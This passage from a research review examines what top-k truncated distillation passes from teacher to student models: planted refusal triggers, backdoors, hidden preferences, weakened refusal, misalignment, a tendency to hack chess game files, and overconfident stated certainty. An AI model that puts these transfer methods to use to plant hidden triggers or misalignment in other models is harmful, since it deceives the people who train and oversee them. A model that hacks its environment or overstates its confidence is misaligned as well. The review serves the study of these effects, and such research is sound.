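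In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) directly compare a teacher's text with its probabilities. They trained teachers to refuse prompts that contained a trigger and answer all others normally. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of prompts with a trigger made from the common words "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt.

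Each student then learned from its teacher on the same 3,000 harmless Dolly questions, without any examples of the planted behavior. One version was trained only on the teacher's written answers. Another was trained on the teacher's scores for the top 1,000 tokens at each position, which the paper sometimes calls the full distribution. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that each student refused.

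| Student | Before distillation | Trained on text | Trained on top 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

The students also learned to tie the refusal to the trigger. Gemma-4B, for example, refused only 4% of the same prompts without it. Most of these results come from a single training run, but the differences are very large. The smaller students learned much less of the behavior, so size matters here, at least for learning a refusal from indirect evidence.

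Part of the explanation may be that the trigger words also appeared separately in ordinary questions. Suppose one such word raised the probability of a refusing first token to 0.001. About three of 3,000 sampled answers would then be refusals. Training on the probabilities instead would give the student the raised value at all 3,000 opening positions, as long as the token ranked in the top 1,000. With a $k$ of 32, the token might be missing from all of them.

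This cannot be the only route, because students also learned to refuse when the trigger was an invented word, "BadMagic". Gemma-4B refused 41.5% of prompts containing it. This transfer resembles the way hidden traits can pass through unrelated data.

The results show that a student can learn a refusal from a top-1,000 list even when the sampled text almost never contains one. Mansurov and colleagues did not vary $k$, so the results do not show how large the list must be. A planted refusal of harmless questions may behave differently from an ordinary refusal of harmful ones.

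The students almost always refused in their own words. None reproduced the teacher's planted sentence exactly, so searching for that sentence would have given a refusal rate of 0% for every student. Mansurov and colleagues instead used another model to judge whether replies were refusals, and it agreed with people on 98% of 50 replies.

A student that sees more of the teacher's distribution can end up less safe. Zhang and colleagues describe an anonymous conference submission in which distillation from probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than distillation from text. This is compatible with the results on planted refusals if probabilities change the student more than text does, for better or worse.

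### Distilling refusals through fifty tokens

Distillation can also make a student refuse more, even when the loss covers very little of the vocabulary. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) restricted on-policy distillation to 50 tokens associated with refusal and used only 100 harmful prompts.

The teacher was the student's starting model with a refusal direction added to its internal activations at every position. This made it refuse almost everything, including at least 96% of harmless requests. To find the tokens, Li and colleagues had this teacher begin eight refusals to each of 160 harmless prompts. At each of the first five to seven positions, they compared every token's probability in the teacher with its probability in the original model, then gave one vote to each of the 200 tokens with the largest relative increase. The 50 tokens with the most votes formed the list, which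 included openings such as "Sorry" and explanatory words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

The student then generated eight replies to each harmful prompt. The loss at each position was a reverse KL divergence over the listed tokens, without rescaling. Unlike a top-k head, the list was the same at every position, so the loss included a word such as "unethical" even where it ranked thousands of places down.

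The table gives average results at temperature 0 over seven safety benchmarks and five tests of general ability.

| Model | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

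The gains were large for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. Unlike the teacher, the students did not refuse everything. On harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.2% to 4.0% for Qwen3 4B.

The model's safety depended heavily on which tokens the loss covered. When Li and colleagues built the list from text by the original Llama 3 8B, without the added refusal direction, it was mostly line breaks and other formatting tokens. After training with that list, the model gave unsafe replies to 75% of the requests in JailbreakBench, compared with 1% before. They had changed how they chose the tokens but not how many they chose, so a count such as $k$ is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows which tokens it includes.

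Rescaling the probabilities over the list made three of the four models even safer. Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe replies fell from 1.48% to 0.21%. But it also damaged general ability, and Llama 3.2 3B's score on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 48.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to training that raised the listed tokens' scores at the expense of all others, which the rescaled loss does not prevent.

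The version without rescaling has the same weakness as other truncated reverse KL losses. A student that minimized it perfectly would give each listed token only $1/e$, or 37%, of the teacher's probability. If the student already starts nearly all its replies to a harmful prompt with "Sorry", the loss would make that opening less likely. The published settings imply only about 25 updates, so the students probably stayed far from this optimum.

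Li and colleagues also trained a version with the loss over the whole vocabulary, but they report only its general ability, which was slightly worse. So their results show that 50 well-chosen tokens can teach refusal, but not whether the full distribution would teach it better.

### The missing test across k

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to testing different cutoffs. It studies unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing certain knowledge. The teacher was Llama 3.2 3B with a prompt telling it to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, and the student was the same model without the prompt. Training used 100 questions about the books and a set of unrelated questions, and compared the two models' scores for the teacher's top $k$ candidates for the start of the reply.

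The student learned the behavior well and kept it more reliably than the teacher did. When a user told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's answers about the books became almost as accurate as the original model's, while the student's answers hardly changed.

Zhong and colleagues tried three values of $k$. The middle columns of the table show how much the student's wording overlapped with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

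| Tokens in the loss | Overlap, Harry Potter questions | Overlap, unrelated questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 | 59.4 |

A larger $k$ made the student slightly worse at withholding the knowledge. If truncation removed refusals, we would expect the opposite. Zhong and colleagues suggest that low-ranked tokens add noise. This is likely, since their loss compares raw scores and gives the 4,000th-ranked token as much weight as the first. A KL divergence would give low-ranked tokens much less weight.

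The overlap measure also does not count refusals, because a wrong answer or gibberish scores as low as "I don't know". One of Zhong and colleagues' comparison methods got a perfect 0 on the Harry Potter questions by ruining the model, which also scored 0 on unrelated questions. The three values of $k$ also skip the range from 10 to 128 that most distillation teams use.

A literature search found no experiment that varies $k$ and measures how often the student refuses harmful requests. Khanbayov and Kurban, in their review of the dispute over truncation, list harms in loss, calibration and tool use but do not mention refusal.

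Such an experiment would need harmful prompts in the distillation data, because otherwise the student never reaches a position where the teacher refuses. It would use the same student, teacher and text throughout, vary $k$ from about 10 to the whole vocabulary, and include a student trained on the text alone. It would also need many more than 50 test prompts, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between compliance rates of 5% and 8% requires about 1,050 separate prompts for each student.

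The choice of $k$ would probably matter most where the teacher refuses only occasionally and in varied words, or where the teacher's top $k$ tokens leave out a complying token that the student overuses, as happened with tool calls.

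## Hidden traits that pass through a truncated teacher

A student can acquire a teacher's trait from training data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their example, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. They found that misalignment can pass to a student in the same way.

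Later experiments, including those in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), mostly follow the same recipe. The teacher receives a hidden instruction that it loves cats, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything else. The student starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies, and then answers questions about its favorite animal.

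The trait must therefore pass to the student through small changes in the probabilities of unrelated tokens. If those changes are mostly in the tail, truncation should block the trait. That would protect a student from a harmful teacher, but it could also block safe habits that pass the same way.

### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some pairs of tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the other's. Each token has an output vector that turns the hidden state into a score for that token. These vectors have a few thousand dimensions, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "087" have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.2. A change in the hidden state along the "owl" vector that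 raises the score of "owl" by 5 also raises the score of "087" by 1, which makes "087" about 2.7 times as likely relative to unaffected tokens.

On this account, an owl-loving teacher writes "087" slightly too often, and a student that learns to do the same becomes more likely to name owls. Zur and colleagues found supporting evidence in Qwen2.5 7B. When they told the model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in the others'.

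Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues tried to block the transfer by excluding unlikely tokens when the teacher wrote the data. With GPT-4.1 nano, they allowed only tokens with a probability above 0.05, which leaves fewer than twenty choices at any position. The owl transfer's success rate fell from 60% to about 28%. Low-probability tokens therefore carried part of the signal, but much of it remained without them.

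The share of the signal carried by single numbers varies between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with one drawn at random from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers. The new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. In OLMo, most of the signal apparently depended on the order of the numbers or on how they followed from the prompt.

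### A preference for bears at different values of k

Tang and colleagues also truncated the teacher's probabilities directly. They trained a teacher, Pythia-160M, on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing that bears are the best-loved animal. This training raised the probability of "bear" from 0.1% to 27.6% on prompts such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the".

The student, a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and a filter removed any text that mentioned bears or used related words. The student then learned from the teacher's top $k$ probabilities at each position, using the same unrescaled loss as the Samsung experiments. For comparison, other students learned with the same $k$ from a placebo teacher trained on documents without animals. Tang and colleagues measured transfer as the difference in the probability of "bear" between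 the two groups.

Tang and colleagues found positive transfer at every $k$ they reported, from 2 to the full vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Transfer peaked at $k$ between 5 and 30, so truncating to a few tokens made it stronger. Each setting had only three students, all with the same teacher, but the same pattern appeared with other animals and with preferences for trees and colors.

They excluded $k=1$ because those students had broken down, with perplexity on ordinary text more than five times the untrained model's. Truncation itself seems to have caused much of this damage. With the larger Pythia-410M as the student, even students of the placebo teacher had 3.13 times the untrained model's perplexity at $k=1$, compared with 1.73 times under the full distribution.

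The peak probably occurs because the top-k loss inflates the targets for the kept tokens. If the teacher gives "bear" a probability of 0.04 and its top ten tokens hold 0.50 in total, the student's target for "bear" is 0.08. Bear-related tokens appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the untrained model's, so they would have received this boost regularly.

Much of this transfer was therefore less hidden than in the number experiments. The teacher's probabilities included the word "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears. To see how much transfer remained without animal names, Tang and colleagues removed the 43 single-token spellings of ten of them, including "bear", from both models' scores before choosing the top ten tokens. Transfer at $k=10$ fell sharply but stayed above the placebo level. Almost none remained when the student was Pythia-410M.

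Tang and colleagues acknowledge that other words related to bears may have carried the remainder. Entanglement is another possibility. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed the name of a commercial entity from the distillation loss, but the student's average probability for that name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting value. The transfer collapsed when Madl made the name's output vector orthogonal to those of its entangled neighbors, but not when he made a random edit of the same size.

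### A skill and a backdoor from 32 probabilities

More complex traits can also pass through a truncated teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) created a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 examples to predict the network's outputs. The trained model then served as the teacher, continuing 250,000 lists of words and answering 10,000 ordinary instructions.

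The student, a fresh copy of the same model, learned from the teacher's top 32 probabilities at each position in this text. Dubiński and colleagues removed digits and words related to the task from both the text and the stored probabilities, then rescaled the remaining probabilities. Another student trained on the same text without the probabilities. The table gives the average error on new inputs.

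| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.05 |
| Student trained on top 32 probabilities | 3.73 |
| Best linear formula | 4.48 |
| Always guessing the average output | 5.46 |
| Student trained on sampled text | 5.88 |

The student that saw only text did worse than guessing the average, but it did learn to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases. The text thus carried the form of the answer, and the probabilities carried some of the content. The student that saw the probabilities had an error 32% below that of guessing the average, the best result from three random networks. With the other two networks, the error was about 17% below.

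In the next experiment, the trait was a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, answered in French if the prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. Three students trained on its probabilities over about 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0% to 38.8% across students) and never for prompts with male names or no name.

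The loss covered only the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence, with both models' probabilities rescaled. It gave no direct gradient to the score of any French word, yet the student's French changed. In the tool-call experiments, a similar omission left a student's unwanted behavior uncorrected. The two results are compatible because changes to shared weights can still alter the omitted tokens' probabilities, but the loss does not control how those probabilities change.

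The backdoor also passed through sampled text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as training on the teacher's probabilities. The student trained on sampled text answered in French for 17.0% of prompts with female names at its best checkpoint and 8.5% at its last. It had a different kind of teacher and a different training setup, so the factor of 50 only roughly indicates how much more the probabilities convey.

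Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a tendency to cheat. They steered a teacher toward hacking the game files in a chess environment by adding a vector to its internal activations. Students trained on the teacher's top 32 probabilities over number sequences attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait.

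### Teachers with weakened refusal

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened refusal in two teachers by subtracting a refusal direction from the teachers' activations at several strengths. Each teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000, and they then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that led to an unsafe reply.

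| Strength of the change | Llama 2 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The first row shows that ordinary fine-tuning caused little loss of refusal here. König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the student's increase in unsafe replies divided by the teacher's. At the greatest strength, the ratio was $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$ for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. Llama students stayed safe until their teacher was badly compromised, while Qwen students became less safe much earlier.

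The teachers wrote their answers by greedy decoding, so the training data contained only their top-ranked tokens. Weakened refusal can therefore pass through text with the whole tail cut off. The trait may have been partly visible in the text, because a teacher less inclined to refuse might also write fewer warnings or sound more eager in harmless answers. König and colleagues did not test random directions of the same strength, which would have shown whether the loss of safety was specific to refusal.

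*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared what different training signals transmit. The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B trained to give harmful replies in one narrow area, such as medical advice. On average, 83.3% of the teachers' test replies were misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students trained on harmless prompts, and a filter removed any misaligned replies the teachers gave to those prompts.

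Training on the teachers' text raised the students' rate to 57.6%, and training on the full distribution over that text raised it to 71.5%. On-policy distillation reached 67.2%, although its loss used only the teacher's probability for the token the student had just generated. All three rates fell to between 24% and 32% when the prompts were mathematics problems. The choice of prompts therefore affected the rate far more than how much of the teacher's distribution the student was trained on.

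The same process can restore safe behavior. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students on harmless prompts, all three methods brought misalignment close to the original model's level.

### Why the cutoffs had different effects

The signal for a trait can be in the head or the tail, and sampling rules affect the two differently. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the signal in a reply $r$ by how much likelier the reply is when the teacher has the trait:

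$$G(r)=\log P_{\text{trait}}(r)-\log P_{\text{neutral}}(r)$$

If the teacher samples from its full distribution, the average of $G$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. With truncated sampling, the average can be negative.

Suppose a teacher chooses between the digits 4 and 7. At one position, the neutral teacher gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the trait swaps the two values. At another, the neutral probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and the trait changes them to 0.96 and 0.04. The table shows the average signal under three sampling rules.

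| Position | Full sampling | Only tokens above 0.05 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.040 |
| Clear favorite | 0.0079 | −0.021 | −0.021 |

Greedy decoding makes the signal from the close choice 50 times stronger, because the teacher always writes 7 where it would have written 4. At the other position, both cutoffs remove the 7 and reverse the signal. The threshold that Zur and colleagues used would therefore block signals that depend on low-probability tokens but leave those from close choices, which fits the partial reduction they saw.

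The close choice is an example of a divergence token, a position where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues eliminated subliminal learning in 2025 by leaving these tokens out of the loss. When Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature, a preference for cats passed on best with greedy decoding, while a preference for eagles passed on best with sampling at higher temperatures. They suggest that the cat teacher was confident at its divergence tokens, while the eagle teacher spread its probability over several digits.

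Truncating stored probabilities removes less information. At the position with a clear favorite, the token 7 has a probability of only 0.04 but ranks second, so a top-10 list keeps it along with its exact probability. Truncation may remove little from number sequences, since 29 tokens cover everything the filter allows. A stored probability is also much more precise than a sampled token. At the position with a close choice, the two-point shift reaches two standard errors only after about 2,500 sampled tokens, while the stored probabilities show it immediately.

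Sampled text can still pass on a trait because weak signals accumulate across many examples. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the strength of the signal in a single example correlated weakly with its immediate effect on the student, at 0.05 to 0.27. For groups of examples, signal strength correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the student moved toward the trait over 200 training steps.

Together, these differences can explain why truncation weakened the owl preference and strengthened the bear preference. This explanation is untested because no team in these studies truncated the same teacher both ways. The teams also used different models and traits, and the word "bear" could appear in the stored lists, while "owl" could not appear in the numbers.

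Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a single vector that shifts its internal activations toward the trait. This would help explain why a few tokens are enough, since any token whose probability the vector changes provides evidence about the vector. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained such a vector directly on their numerical task, it matched the student on ordinary inputs and did much worse on inputs halfway between whole numbers.

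Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights rather than a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights in Pythia-160M, so transfer does not require added weights.

An inherited trait can also be easy to miss if the student is tested without the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in up to 50.4% of replies with that prompt, but in at most 13.1% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

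## Hedges and stated confidence after distillation

A distilled student can sound more certain than it should for reasons that have little to do with truncation. The clearest cases come from self-distillation, where the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as the correct solution. The student therefore learns to write as if it already had the answer.

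A model can express certainty through the probabilities it assigns to tokens, through a stated confidence such as "Confidence: 0.85", and through hedging words. The Samsung calibration errors cover only token probabilities. Any of the three can be miscalibrated even when the others are not. A model that answers a question correctly in 60% of samples may still write "Confidence: 1.0" every time, because the number is text it has learned to generate. Or it may state 0.6 and then explain its answer without hedging.

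Stated confidence can be a poor guide even without distillation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently do better than an estimate based on the step number alone.

### A teacher that already has the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. In both, the student writes an answer and a confidence number, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence from the teacher over the whole reply, including that number. The teacher's prompt contains a correct answer, which comes from the dataset in SDFT and from the student's own samples in SDPO.

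Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's chance when it also has the information $z$. A calibrated student would state $\mu(x)$. Zhang and colleagues show that the teacher's average chance depends on how the team chooses $z$:

$$\mathbb E_z[\mu_T(x,z)]=\mu(x)\ \text{for a fair sample of } z,\qquad \mathbb E_z[\mu_T(x,z)]>\mu(x)\ \text{for helpful } z$$

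Suppose half of all possible hints raise the teacher's accuracy to 90% and the other half mislead it, lowering its accuracy to 10%. The average is 50%, which would be the right confidence for a student that is right half the time. But teams supply only helpful hints, so the teacher's confidence fits 90% accuracy, and the student learns to state that same confidence without having the hint.

Part of the effect may come from the teacher copying its prompt. The example answer in the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher could repeat that number without estimating its confidence.

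### The measured overconfidence

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use. The table shows the average stated confidence, followed by the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the results of a repair described below.

| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDFT with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7 / 31.0 | 97.2 / 49.1 | 38.2 / 50.0 |
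| Qwen, tool use | 97.1 / 64.7 | 99.6 / 67.6 | 69.9 / 70.6 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1 / 33.8 | 88.2 / 45.2 | 52.9 / 44.8 |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1 / 54.4 | 98.1 / 67.6 | 89.1 / 72.1 |

Stated confidence rose in every row, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. The same happened with SDPO. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widens the gap, but it narrowed in all eight comparisons in their own results. The models were badly overconfident both before and after distillation.

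Distillation sometimes made stated confidence less informative. When Qwen states nearly 100% for everything, its stated confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On tool use, the chance that a correct answer had a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5% after SDFT. But on chemistry it rose from 31% to 39%, and SDPO raised this chance for both models on both tasks.

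The repair gives the student a confidence target based on its own performance. For each question, the training program samples eight answers from the student and checks them. If five are correct, the target is 0.625. The program replaces the stated confidence in both the student's reply and the teacher's extra information with this number, then computes the usual loss. The rest of the reply stays the same, so the student can still learn how the teacher solves the problem.

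The repair reduced overconfidence in every row of results, though by uneven amounts, with little or no loss of accuracy. Qwen's stated confidence almost matched its accuracy on tool use but fell 12 points below it on chemistry, and Olmo was still 17 points overconfident on tool use. The method needs a way to check answers. When none is available, Zhang and colleagues compare the student's answers with one from the teacher, which worked nearly as well in their tests.

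They also trained Qwen on tool use and tested it on chemistry. The ordinary student's stated confidence was 96% and its accuracy was 37%, compared with 33% and 44% for the repaired student. The repaired student was no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so it seems to have learned to state lower numbers in general. But the repair improved this ability in Olmo on the new task.

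### Doubt in written reasoning

Hedging words can start to disappear before any student model is trained. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. They varied how much of the solution the prompt contained and counted the model's uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe".

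| Extra information in the prompt | Correct | Tokens per reply | Doubt words per reply | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A reply written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the number of doubt words fell by 95%. Shorter replies account for much of this, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds.

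Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct replies. Training on replies it wrote without seeing the solution slightly lowered its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on replies it wrote after seeing the solution lowered the score to 20.2%. Those replies were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens each instead of 12,000, so the larger drop could come from missing steps as well as missing expressions of doubt.

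A more direct test suggests that expressing less doubt is part of the cause. Kim and colleagues penalized the model whenever it wrote one of the ten words during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its replies became shorter and its scores fell, though less than they did with SDPO.

SDPO also reduced expressions of uncertainty more broadly, from an average of 21.4 per reply before training to 9.2 after, as counted by GPT-5.4. The DeepSeek model's average next-token entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off also expressed less doubt, but its entropy stayed at about 0.100, so a model can hedge less without becoming more certain, on average, about its next token.

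The model uses these words mostly to comment on its own reasoning. They may not predict whether it keeps hedges such as "may" in its answers to users, which Kim and colleagues did not measure.

### Eight hundred traces without doubt

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove doubt more selectively. They told each of five models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained it on 800 of the resulting solutions, all with correct answers. No model received the solution in advance.

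The table shows the percentage of AIME24 problems each model solved. The first column is the untrained score Kim and colleagues used for comparison, the model's best under several sampling settings. The second column comes from their separate test of those settings.

| Model | Untrained, best setting | Untrained, greedy decoding | Trained without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 80.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
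| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 50.0 | – | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 base, 14B | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 base, 8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

All five scores fell, but the result for Qwen2.5-7B is weak evidence. Its score fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, or from four solved problems to two, and the untrained model also scored 6.7% when sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The model also expressed little doubt before training. In 4,800 solutions, Kim and colleagues found none in which doubt alone led it to correct a mistake.

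The large drop for the 32-billion-parameter model is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues mainly used greedy decoding for scores of this kind. If they also used it for the trained model, the fairer comparison is between 50.0% and 43.3%.

### Testing the tail explanation

Truncation could have caused these losses only if hedging words were in the part of the distribution that training discards. Neither paper by Kim and colleagues gives the words' ranks, but the available figures suggest that they are usually near the top. The ten doubt words made up about 1.4% of the DeepSeek model's text when it had no solution. At the positions where it wrote them, its entropy averaged 1.34, compared with 0.385 overall. If the unit is nats, 1.34 corresponds to a choice among about four equally likely tokens, so a top-100 list from this model would normally include the doubt word.

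A teacher given the solution may rank the same hedging word much lower, because the solution leaves less uncertainty. The teacher's list would then omit the word during on-policy training. This could preserve the student's hedging because, as with tool calls, a loss that rescales both models' probabilities does not directly lower the probability of an omitted token.

Three results suggest that the teacher's information is the main cause. First, doubt disappeared even in experiments that trained on written text alone, without stored probabilities. Second, when Kim and colleagues raised $k$ from 100 to 256 in SDPO, the training and final scores hardly changed. Third, Zhang and colleagues used the teacher's top 100 tokens for both ordinary SDPO and repaired SDPO, which changes the target. On tool use, Qwen's stated confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy 66.2% with ordinary SDPO, compared with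 65.2% and 70.9% with the repair, so the repair removed the overconfidence.

A loss over the full vocabulary could also remove hedges. Suppose the teacher is shown a solution, and gives "Wait" a probability of 20% with half of the solutions and 0.02% with the other half. The student isn't shown the solution, so it must use one probability for both cases. Minimizing the average reverse KL divergence makes the student's probabilities proportional to the geometric means of the teacher's. If all the remaining probability is on one other token, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.7%. Forward KL would give 10%, the arithmetic mean of the teacher's probabilities.

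No experiment has tested this reasoning directly, because even a $k$ of 256 is far from the full vocabulary. A better test would use a teacher without extra information, vary $k$ up to the whole vocabulary, and count the hedges in the students' answers.

The tail may matter more when a student has to learn to express doubt. In their earlier paper, Kim and colleagues trained several models on 800 public solutions that used "wait" an average of 77 times each. Some models' scores rose to as much as 2.6 times their starting value, while others' fell sharply. Before training, the models that improved gave the doubt words a low but reasonable probability, while those that got worse gave them far less. This is a correlation across a few models, but it suggests that a student learns hedging more easily if the probability it gives those words isn't too low to begin with.

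Kim and colleagues also blocked nine doubt words during sampling, which is similar to truncation that always removes the same tokens. The scores of two DeepSeek models fell by around 10%. The models partly replaced the blocked words with phrases such as "hold on" and "it's possible that".

### Doubt that the model did not need

Some of the lost hedging was unnecessary. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine points where four reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible error. It found that the reasoning was correct in 76% of these cases on average.

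Doubt can help even when it is usually mistaken, because some errors produce no contradiction that would reveal them. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway through and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" Continuing from there led to a correct answer in around 15% of cases. Without the added sentence, solutions cut off 90% of the way through almost never reached a correct answer when continued.

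Expressing doubt seems to help a model more when its problems are varied. SDPO shortened replies and raised accuracy on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, but Kim and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on varied mathematics problems, especially those unlike the training problems. Reinforcement learning also reduced Qwen3-8B's doubt words but left its scores largely stable, so the model was probably using more of them than it needed. Counting lost hedges is therefore a poor way to measure harm unless researchers also check whether the doubt was justified.

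### Hedges under different sampling settings

Sampling settings can change how often a model drops hedges when it rewrites someone else's text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original.

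With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. These rates are approximate because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical person did.

Greedy decoding made changes in certainty 9% to 20% more common, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. One possible reason is that a model can spread its probability over several hedges. If "is" has a probability of 0.35, "may" 0.25, "might" 0.20 and "could" 0.20, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps all four words and the model hedges 65% of the time, whereas greedy decoding always chooses "is".

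Belem and colleagues did not test sampling without truncation, so their results do not show whether top-p removes hedges. They do suggest a risk for distillation from text. If a teacher model rewrites medical or scientific documents with greedy decoding, the student will probably be trained on fewer hedges than the originals contained. Repeated rewriting can add to the loss. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% expressed more certainty than the original after one round and 40% after five.

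Explicit instructions to preserve certainty, preserve meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average change over many paraphrases could be close to zero even though two in five still altered the certainty of the original.

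## Refusals under high temperature and truncated sampling

If a model refuses a request under greedy decoding, each token of that refusal is the most probable one at its position, so every top-k or top-p setting keeps it. Truncated sampling can lose the refusal only by drawing a different token that also survives the cutoff, which is more likely at a high temperature.

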